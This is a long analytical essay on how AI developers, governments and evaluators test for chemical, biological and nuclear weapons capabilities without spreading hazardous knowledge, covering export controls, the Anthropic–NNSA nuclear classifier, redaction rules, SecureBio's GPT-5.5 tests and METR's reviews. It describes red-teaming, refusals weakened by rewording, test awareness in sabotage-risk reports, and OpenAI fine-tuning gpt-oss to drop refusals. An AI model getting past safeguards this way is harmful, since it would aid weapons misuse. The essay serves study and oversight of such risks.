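The United States has no born-secret rule for chemical or biological weapons. Export controls may instead cover unpublished technical knowledge about them, and can apply inside a company's own offices.

Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States has exported it. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the regulations treat the technology as having gone to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A company can release technology by talking or writing about it, or by letting someone see something that reveals it. Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons. The State Department's rules on military technology are similar,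 but they also count countries where the person used to be a citizen.

An AI company with staff on work visas may need a government licence before some of them can open a particular file, depending on the technology and the country. Whoever sets permissions for that file has to consider each person's nationality as well as their need to know.

Published information is largely exempt, so these rules don't cover most of what a model learns from scientific papers. They are more likely to cover an expert's unpublished notes on how to run a production process, which is the kind of material a company might commission for a test.

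The export regulations don't specifically address text that a model generates, so it is unclear how they apply. The Commerce Department exempts information that has been made public without restrictions on its further spread. A model's answer to one user may draw only on public papers, but nobody has published the answer itself. If it contains controlled technology and the user is a foreign person, the company might have made an export without knowing what it sent or to whom.

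### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear stockpile, worked together under these constraints. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* describes the first stage. From April 2024, NNSA specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret computing environment that Anthropic prepared with its partner Amazon Web Services. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment.

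The setting matters because in an ordinary test on Anthropic's computers, the company's staff could have read the questions and inferred what the specialists considered important. In a classified environment, the specialists could ask anything and judge the answers against secret information. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders don't know whether the models gave any worrying help.

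After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic stresses that the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company's team, and has elsewhere called the list controlled but not classified. The engineers therefore learned which features of a conversation suggest weapons development, without necessarily learning the secrets that explain why. They used the list to build a classifier that labels nuclear conversations in real time.

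Checking the classifier was harder because the NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified information, and Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations. They used synthetic conversations instead. Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, some harmful and some innocent, from examples that the NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, whose specialists checked that the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

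This arrangement is clever because neither side needed the information the other was withholding. A specialist can tell whether an invented prompt is dangerous without reading real conversations, and an engineer can correct a wrong label without knowing the physics behind it. But Anthropic can't tell whether the NNSA left an important indicator off the list because it was too secret to share, and the NNSA has no way to check how closely the invented prompts resemble what people type.

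### How much does 96 per cent accuracy prove?

In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, so 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. It labelled the other 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts as harmless, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. All the mistakes were missed harmful prompts, so the harmful share is the overall error rate divided by the miss rate, 0.038 / 0.052, or about 0.73. A set of exactly 300 would have about 219 harmful prompts and 81 innocent ones, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the harmful ones.

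Real traffic is very different from this. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare, and most of them presumably come from students, engineers and people following the news. Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of conversations that are harmful. If one in a thousand were harmful, a program that labelled everything harmless would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would detect none of the harmful ones.

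A test with no false alarms on 81 innocent prompts is also too small to show that false alarms are very rare. Even if those prompts were a fair sample, the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects would produce about 3,600 false alarms.

They weren't a fair sample, as Anthropic found when it began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know about the classifier.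 This is encouraging, though red teamers on a routine exercise may write more openly than someone with a real project to hide. The published figures also don't show how well the classifier works against people who know about it and try to avoid it.

The test is also limited because the NNSA supplied both the indicators that shaped the classifier and the examples that shaped the test. It shows that the engineers understood what the agency told them, but little about how the classifier would handle a route to a weapon that the agency left out.

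Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. She argued in Wired in October 2025 that if Claude had never trained on sensitive nuclear material, its failure to produce any would not show that the NNSA's questions were thorough. She thought a classifier built on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient. She also questioned whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive information.

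Her argument is a good reason not to treat the red-teaming as proof that Claude is safe, particularly while the findings remain secret. It does less to undermine the indicator list, because the NNSA's specialists know what a weapons project involves and could have written useful indicators without testing a model first.

Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right approach. Morland worked without an AI model, as did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976 to show that the government should guard plutonium more strictly. If many people can soon obtain a design, controls on materials become more important than controls on text. But a classifier costs little by comparison, and a company can run one without giving up any other protection, so this is mainly an argument against relying on a classifier.

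Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the arrangement depends on the government's willingness to take part. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. President Trump ordered federal offices to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company went to court. If the order covers the NNSA, the agency's specialists could hardly retest new versions of Claude, and their earlier findings would become less relevant with each new model.

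### Reading secrets and learning them

The NNSA kept its secrets out of Anthropic's models, but in March 2026 the Pentagon was considering letting AI companies train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes discussions about military versions of commercial models that would learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until then, language models on classified networks had answered questions about such material but had not been trained on it.

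*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how a model can use secret documents without being trained on them. For example, an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq might ask how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. Software searches a library that contains only documents the analyst may see and passes the relevant ones, along with the question, to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Such systems don't change the model's weights, and they often delete the exchange when the session ends. If the analyst asks about spies in China, the model can't use secret files on the subject because they are in neither the library nor its training data.

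Training a model on the files would put their information in its weights, so every analyst who used the model could ask about any of them. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," said Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for the safer kind of library. He has a commercial interest in that view, but people without such an interest share it. Emily Harding, who also used to work at the CIA and now studies defence technology at a think tank, called the problem a Catch-22, because training a model on enough information to make it useful also puts too much information in it.

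Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports a similar warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He was worried that if the whole Defense Department used one model, staff with a low clearance might get information meant for those with a higher one. He was not worried about the secrets reaching the public, since the military versions would be separate from the commercial ones.

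The Pentagon could avoid this by training a separate copy of the model for each group of people with the same access. That would restore the barriers, but it would be expensive, and no copy could make connections across all the files, which is much of the reason to train on them. Alternatively, the Pentagon could train one model and tell it not to reveal certain facts to certain users. Keeping an agent's name secret would then depend on the model following that instruction.

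Under the reported plan, training would take place in data centres that the government has approved for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. These rules protect the training files well but don't settle how to classify the finished weights, which might have to be as secret as the most secret document used in training. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. That trial could show whether training is useful, but it would reveal little about leaks unless the testers also marked some of the images as off limits and tried to extract that information from the models.

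Since March, the Pentagon has given AI companies much more access to its secret networks. On 1 May it cleared eight firms, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy AI on networks for secret and more highly classified information (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). A senior Pentagon official told reporters that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic's models by September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

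None of this shows that training on classified data has begun. At the end of August the department launched ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for sensitive but unclassified work. OpenAI said the data would stay in the government's environment and that it would not use the data to train its public or commercial models, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). That promise does not rule out training a model that only the military uses. Contract records might eventually show whether training on classified data has begun. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, including a contract for OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but many of the documents are heavily redacted.

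The safer method works only if files are labelled correctly, because the library relies on the labels to keep files from the wrong readers. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools that help officials classify and declassify documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Air Force had blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification, and counted a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Overclassification would make a model less useful, while too low a label would expose a secret file to people who shouldn't see it. If the department trained a model on such a file, correcting the label later would not remove the file's contents from the model's weights.

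### What AI laws require on security and redaction

Secrecy laws protect information that the government has an interest in. They don't require a company to guard a threat model it wrote itself or to restrict its helpful-only models. Newer AI laws come closer to requiring such precautions, mainly by making developers describe what they do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of the models trained with the most computing power, if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages risks from its internal use of its models. The company must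 also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those internal-use risks. A developer that had to write such a summary might have noticed earlier that its contractors were using models without classifiers, although the law doesn't specify which internal uses to examine.

SB 53 excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form without an AI model. The government took nearly the opposite position in the Progressive case, arguing that assembling public facts was itself dangerous. How much the law excludes depends largely on the meaning of "substantially similar", since a model may produce a clear and accurate plan from papers that no reader would have put together. SB 53 also excludes the lawful activities of the federal government, so it would do little to prevent a badly designed Pentagon training project.

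Federal law may limit what states can do about nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson argued that the Atomic Energy Act might already give the federal government exclusive authority over it. They were writing about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have held developers liable for mass-casualty harms, but which the governor vetoed. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so it seems less exposed to that objection.

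New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows the California law and has similar requirements for a published framework. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

Both states let a company redact what it publishes to protect public safety, so neither forces it to publish a list of the weapons scenarios that worry it most. California also allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The company must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, which is useful because a company might be tempted to hide an embarrassing weakness among the dangerous details. They still have to trust the company's explanation.

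The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, is more specific about people. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. They also agree to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. Like the American laws, the code concentrates on weights and has no comparable rule for expert answer keys or transcripts of successful jailbreaks.

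Signatories have to publish only a summary of their safety reports, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, gets the reports without these cuts, except for material that national security laws forbid a company to share. A European regulator could therefore read Anthropic's full account of its biological safeguards but receive no information about its nuclear safeguards.

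## Can a dangerous capability be tested without spreading the knowledge?

A regulator who reads a company's full safety report still depends on the tests behind it. A good test needs hard questions, correct answers and a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse requests. All three can be hazardous. The questions can show an attacker which problems matter, the answers solve those problems, and the model can solve others.

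Testers can make a test safer, but they usually learn less from it. A high score on textbook biology is weak evidence of weapons knowledge, and if nobody has checked the answer key, a low score may come from errors in the key. Companies and outside testers have tried publishing only questions on related subjects, keeping the hazardous questions private, supervising participants, and leaving the most sensitive tests to governments.

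### Public questions about neighbouring knowledge

Most early tests for weapons knowledge were private to the companies that wrote them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this held back research, because outsiders couldn't use the tests to measure the danger or to test ways of reducing it. But they also thought that publishing sensitive questions would help attackers, so they published proxy questions instead, under the name Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

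The WMDP Benchmark sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science, which a model ought to keep, and the highest is directly usable weapons information. All the benchmark's questions come from the middle level, expert knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the hazardous kind. For example, someone who wants to develop a new virus would draw on earlier research into making existing viruses more dangerous. A model that knows nothing about that research probably can't help much with the new virus.

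Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Outside biosecurity experts advised the team on which subjects it could safely cover, and the team removed sensitive information and anything that US export controls restrict. The paper reports 4,157 multiple-choice questions, though a later count of the public set is 3,668. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 each.

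A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li, Pan and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. WMDP can't show that such a model is dangerous, because the screening removed the questions that would have come closest to showing it. The test therefore becomes less useful as models improve. Publication also lets the questions and answers get into training data, after which a model might score well from memory.

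Researchers can still use WMDP to check whether they have removed knowledge from a model, which was its other purpose.

### Keeping the questions private

A private test can include questions closer to the hazardous material. SecureBio's 322-question Virology Capabilities Test concentrates on methods that could also serve a weapons project. It leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, so even this test relies partly on proxies. SecureBio also has a test on human pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse, and another with 96 questions on biology that only a few specialists know.

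Privacy keeps the answers away from attackers and out of training data. But readers have to trust that SecureBio's questions are relevant and its answers correct, and SecureBio has to protect a collection of expert answers that somebody might want to steal. Privacy is also limited in practice, because a developer that hosts the model on its own computers receives every question a tester sends unless the two sides arrange to prevent it.

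### Trials with people

Question sets measure a model's knowledge, but not how much a person could do with its help. To measure that, testers have to give people weapons-related tasks, and the participants may learn from them. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes how the company tried to limit what participants learned.

The study's participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 got a helpful-only version, and the students with GPT-4 got the ordinary one. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks covering the stages of an attack from planning to release. Experts marked the answers without knowing which participants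 had used the model.

Each of the five tasks involved a different biological agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. OpenAI accepted only biologists who were American citizens or permanent residents, checked them for criminal records, trained them to handle sensitive information and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. They worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones. Apart from one example, OpenAI did not publish the tasks or the marking guide.

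Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons it made. OpenAI noted that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy.

The precautions partly explain why the result was so unclear. OpenAI kept the study small to save money and time, but also to limit how many people saw the tasks. With 25 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect, for a simple one-sided test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. To detect a difference half that size, OpenAI would have had to expose about 400 people to the material, four times as many as it did. Security rules also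 prevented GPT-4 from browsing the web or running data analysis, either of which might have made it more helpful. The five-hour limit probably mattered less, since only two people failed to finish.

GPT-4 is an old model, and the more recent trial with 57 novices found a much larger benefit from newer models. OpenAI's precautions are still a useful example, particularly the decision to use a different agent for each task.

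A laboratory trial is riskier because a participant who succeeds has made something dangerous. In a 2026 trial, Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving 153 novices harmless stand-in tasks. Such a trial can test whether a model helps people with practical work as well as written work, which OpenAI's study could not. But the testers have to assume that people's results on the stand-in tasks predict their results on the real ones, and they can't check this without having people attempt the real tasks.

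### Leaving the most sensitive tests to governments

Government specialists can ask questions that nobody else should write down and keep the results secret, as American nuclear specialists did when they tested Claude. This prevents the knowledge from spreading, but it also means that almost nobody else can check the questions and answers for mistakes.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both shared details of their safeguards with the British and American AI institutes. But the institutes sometimes have little time to test a model. Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

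### What could SecureBio learn about GPT-5.5?

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. OpenAI turned off the filter that blocks biological content but left the model's own refusals in place, so SecureBio did not have a helpful-only model that would attempt everything.

This made little difference on the question sets. The later version scored 52.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and did better than every expert who had taken it. The experts had often answered only some of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. The model scored 64.7 per cent on the test about dangerous human pathogens, again above all the experts, and refused only 0.1 per cent of the questions.

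Two other models did better on the pathogen questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent of the test and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent. The few questions Claude Opus 4 answered may have been unusually easy, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it would have done on the others.

Refusals caused more trouble when SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 longer tasks to carry out on a computer. In one set of nine protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio couldn't draw firm conclusions about its ability. But it sometimes declined a task, proposed a safer alternative, and then produced work that met the original request in part or in full. In one of the nine tasks it refused every time and still earned marks, which a tester would have missed by scoring every refusal as zero.

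Three of SecureBio's biologists also spent about 22 hours in total talking to the models, which usually gave general ideas and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the models helped novices, but might still let experienced scientists identify the main obstacles in a project and find a direction for their research. Some refusals weakened when the testers reworded their requests. The testers did not systematically try to jailbreak the models, so SecureBio was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

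SecureBio also tried to measure whether GPT-5.5 refuses the right requests, using 542 prompts that experts had sorted into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful ones than GPT-5.4 had. But GPT-5.4's classifiers were on during its test and GPT-5.5's were off, so the comparison couldn't show which model would be safer in public use. Testers need to test a model with its safeguards off and then on to learn both what it can do and what it will do for customers.

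SecureBio published the scores, the refusal rates and a general description of what each test covers, but not the test questions or the full conversations. It quoted one refusal that gave away several correct answers, but replaced those answers and the purpose of the request with descriptions in brackets. SecureBio did not list what else it had left out. Readers can see that GPT-5.5 knows a great deal of practical virology, but they have to rely on SecureBio's judgement that its partial answers were useful.

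### How much should an outside evaluator see?

OpenAI gave SecureBio less access than Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum for evaluating a leading model. The researchers propose describing such access in three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its replies. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model or see part of its workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine and change its internal calculations. A company might also share information about the training data, how it will set up the released product, its own test results and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and shared information into three levels, which they match to standards in the European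 Union's code of practice.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including helpful-only and partly trained versions; read its reasoning; turn classifiers on and off | Standing instructions, dual-use topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
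| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see word probabilities and classifier responses | Also how the company ran its own tests and configured the product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also examine and alter the model's internal calculations and inspect the classifiers directly | Also full internal reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, prompts for attacking the safeguards, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

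SecureBio's access included the two versions and the disabled filter, which belong to AL1, but not a helpful-only model. The access dates also cover only six weekdays, while the European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In about a week, evaluators can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Evaluators with more access to a model should miss fewer dangerous abilities. If they can only ask questions, their results depend heavily on how well they ask, and no one can try every wording. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, and it gives a more reliable estimate of a model's full abilities. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without significant security risks. They report that outside evaluators have not yet had white-box access to a company's closed models.

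The drawback is that more people handle sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues consider a leak unlikely and recommend precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access logs, background checks and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. Evaluators can also run deeper tests remotely, so that the weights never leave the company's computers.

These access levels are ranked by how far an evaluator can see into the model. The ranking is a reasonable guide to the risk of losing trade secrets, but a weaker one to the risk of spreading weapons knowledge. A helpful-only model is at the lowest level, although anyone who can use it can ask for a dangerous answer. The main risk from sharing word probabilities, at the next level, is revealing how the company built the model. A company concerned about weapons might therefore be more careful about who uses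 its helpful-only model than about some of the technical access ranked above it. AL3 access could spread weapons knowledge as well as trade secrets, because the internal transcripts may contain hazardous answers and the attack prompts could help someone obtain more.

### What companies leave out, and what they could report safely

After testing, the company has to decide how much to publish. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out proprietary information, information that could help an attacker, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. Omitting the preliminary analyses is harder to justify because, although they may well be misleading, they may also reveal the company's doubts.

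Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 deals with a different danger, that the model might undermine the company's work on its own initiative. Anthropic cut passages that it thought would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others whose commercial sensitivity outweighed any benefit to the public. As with its pilot report the year before, it let technical staff and some outside reviewers read the cut passages, and said it would ask the reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate.

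A company can report a good deal about a biological test without revealing anything dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for doing this, developed with advice from 23 experts in governments, companies, universities and other organisations. Under the checklist, a company should report how many questions the test had, who wrote the marking criteria and whether the graders agreed with each other. It should also identify the exact version of the model it tested, state which safeguards were on, and give human experts' results and the uncertainty in the scores. Before it draws a conclusion, it should explain what result would have led to a different one. The checklist also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

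These details can change what a score means. If a company tests a model only with its safeguards on, the model may look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. McCaslin and colleagues also cite a laboratory-protocol test that OpenAI ran on its o3 model. OpenAI had changed the published multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which made the test harder and more realistic. A reader who didn't know about the change could have compared o3's score with results from the easier version.

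Other items on the checklist are more sensitive, such as the request for a sample question with the model's answer. McCaslin and colleagues, citing the Frontier Model Forum, warn that some details of a test could help malicious users, and that companies must consider this before publishing. They advise companies to leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. This seems a sensible compromise, because readers would at least learn that someone qualified had seen the missing material and what they thought of it.

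The checklist assesses only how well a company reports a test. A company could follow every item and still have asked the wrong questions, but other experts would be more likely to notice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist, makes this argument for publishing more detail. Several developers already share more with government institutes, but fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

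### Can a reviewer check what the public can't?

Redaction lets a company choose which of its claims outsiders can check. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have used flawed or selective evidence to mislead the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions data, and the drug company Merck hid worrying results about its medicine Vioxx for five years.

An AI company can reply that independent reviewers read the full text. Anthropic has tried this with METR, and readers can judge from the published reviews how well it worked.

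For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy of the report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit to the public, although the company could have released part of one. METR said the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

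METR's main objections were to arguments in the public version of the report, so in this case, at least, redaction had not hidden the main weaknesses. METR thought Anthropic had not done enough to find out whether Claude recognised its safety tests as tests, and had relied too heavily on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones.

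METR's second review did depend on private information. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) looked again at the survey, in which five employees had at first suggested that Claude might meet the threshold or come close to it. Anthropic had contacted them to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met it. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it asked for a correction. An ordinary reader would not have known to do so. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support that conclusion.

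METR was therefore willing to criticise Anthropic and able to find a mistake. That is good evidence for the company's reply, except on chemical and biological weapons. METR did not review the two sections on them in the same report, and said it lacked expertise in that field. Public safety gives a company the best reason to redact those sections, and readers most need someone else to check them.

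Reviewers can also miss information that the company did not include in its report, as Anthropic's own staff did with the feedback platforms. METR privately learned several things that were not in the sabotage report, and it did not examine whether Anthropic should have included each of them. Some of this information led METR to drop objections. The public then had to trust METR's account of evidence that Anthropic had chosen to share with it. This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but other experts still cannot repeat the check.

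METR's independence had limits too. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the reviews and veto their publication. As a result, METR reworded one minor point in the first review but changed nothing in the second. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had failed to appear. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, which would remove any doubt about whether a review had been blocked.

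Timing is a harder problem. METR began the second review in March and published it on 8 May (METR, 2026), when Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months. Both reviews relied partly on the absence of serious incidents or surprising new abilities in that time. A reviewer who had to decide before release wouldn't have that evidence, and it would be a poor basis for judging biological risk anyway, since a weapons project could take months and leave no public sign until someone used the weapon.

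A reviewer can at least tell readers whether the missing text matters. METR does this at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A similar statement from a biosecurity organisation would make a redacted weapons report easier to trust. SecureBio and the government institutes have the expertise that METR lacks, but they would need to see the company's questions, answers and full results, run their own tests, and have enough time to object before the model's release.

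## What new hazards does training on such material create?

When evaluators find a dangerous ability in a model, the company usually builds a safeguard, which produces more hazardous material, such as the examples used to train a classifier. To learn how badly someone could misuse a model, a company may have to build the misused version itself. Some of the hazardous knowledge from this work remains in the weights of new models, and deleting the training files does not remove it.

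### The by-products of a filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in data filtering, which means removing hazardous documents from the training text before a model learns from it. The team first had to find the CBRN documents in an enormous collection of mostly harmless text. To compare several automatic methods for doing this, they needed documents already labeled harmful or harmless. They had none, so they asked models to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology exam questions. A helpful-only version of the same model produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the public set of proxy questions.

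WMDP leaves out the most sensitive material, which limited the danger, but an answer can contain more than the question does.

One of the methods used a "canary model", which is a model that knows hazardous text unusually well. The method compares how well the canary and an ordinary base model predict the same document. A language model reads a document one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, its loss on the document *d* is

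*L*(*d*) = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that predicts the text well has a low loss. The document's score is the base model's loss minus the canary's:

score(*d*) = *L*(*d*) for the base model − *L*(*d*) for the canary

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model has a loss of 3.2 on a weapons document and the canary has a loss of 2.2. The score is the difference, 1.0, which means the canary gave the actual tokens about 2.7 times as much probability on average. On a news story about a hospital, the base model's loss is 2.1 and the canary's is 2.0, so the score is 0.1. A filter that removes everything above 0.5 would remove the weapons document and keep the news story. The canary's loss alone would be misleading, because the canary predicted the news story better than the weapons document. Subtracting it from the base model's loss corrects for some text being easier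 for any model to predict.

The method works only if the canary has learned the material that the company wants to keep out of its other models. Chen and colleagues built canaries both by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents, which created a new set of weights, and by putting such documents in the prompt of a helpful-only model, which left its weights unchanged.

In the end, Chen and colleagues used neither. They chose a small fine-tuned classifier, which needed little enough compute to run on the whole collection and modestly reduced what the finished model knew about weapons. A classifier made by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions did best on the synthetic documents, but when they added it to the small classifier as a second step, the filter stopped working. They suggest that real training documents may differ from the synthetic ones. If so, the helpful-only model's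 hazardous documents were also an imperfect test.

### Which of these would be dangerous in the wrong hands?

The fine-tuned canary is probably the worst thing to lose, because it can write new text like its training documents and has had no refusal training since it was fine-tuned. The harm would depend on those documents. If a helpful-only Claude wrote them, the canary gained little knowledge that Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't already have, and newer models have much more. If a company used its specialists' unpublished notes, the canary could give a thief knowledge that no public model has.

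The synthetic documents are less dangerous because they answer published questions and some of the answers may be wrong. Anthropic also compiled a list of CBRN weapons-related terms that deserve extra caution, and the filter could search documents for them. The list contains no instructions, but it is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, and someone could memorise part of it.

The classifier can't write anything, but someone who stole it could use it to find weapons documents in a large collection of papers, just as the developer uses it to find them among billions of harmless ones. The thief could also check privately whether a reworded document escaped detection. Filtering also gathers the removed documents. Each may be freely available, but compiling them all in one folder would itself create a hazard. Anthropic's staff read samples of the flagged documents to check that the filter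 was catching the right things. Chen and colleagues do not describe how the company stored any of this material or whether it deleted it.

### Making a model as dangerous as possible

OpenAI went further before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights, fine-tune them and run them outside the company's control, and OpenAI couldn't take them back if they proved dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that other developers had mostly tested whether the released version of an open-weight model refuses harmful requests, although a determined attacker would change the model first.

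They therefore took the role of an attacker, imagining a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. First they trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

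The biology version learned to use a web browser and trained on both public and private data. The public data included WMDP, a set of questions that researchers wrote to measure hazardous knowledge, which was used here to increase it. The private data included a dataset about tacit knowledge that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI's o3 model also inserted mistakes into laboratory protocols from the internet so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. The hacking version trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

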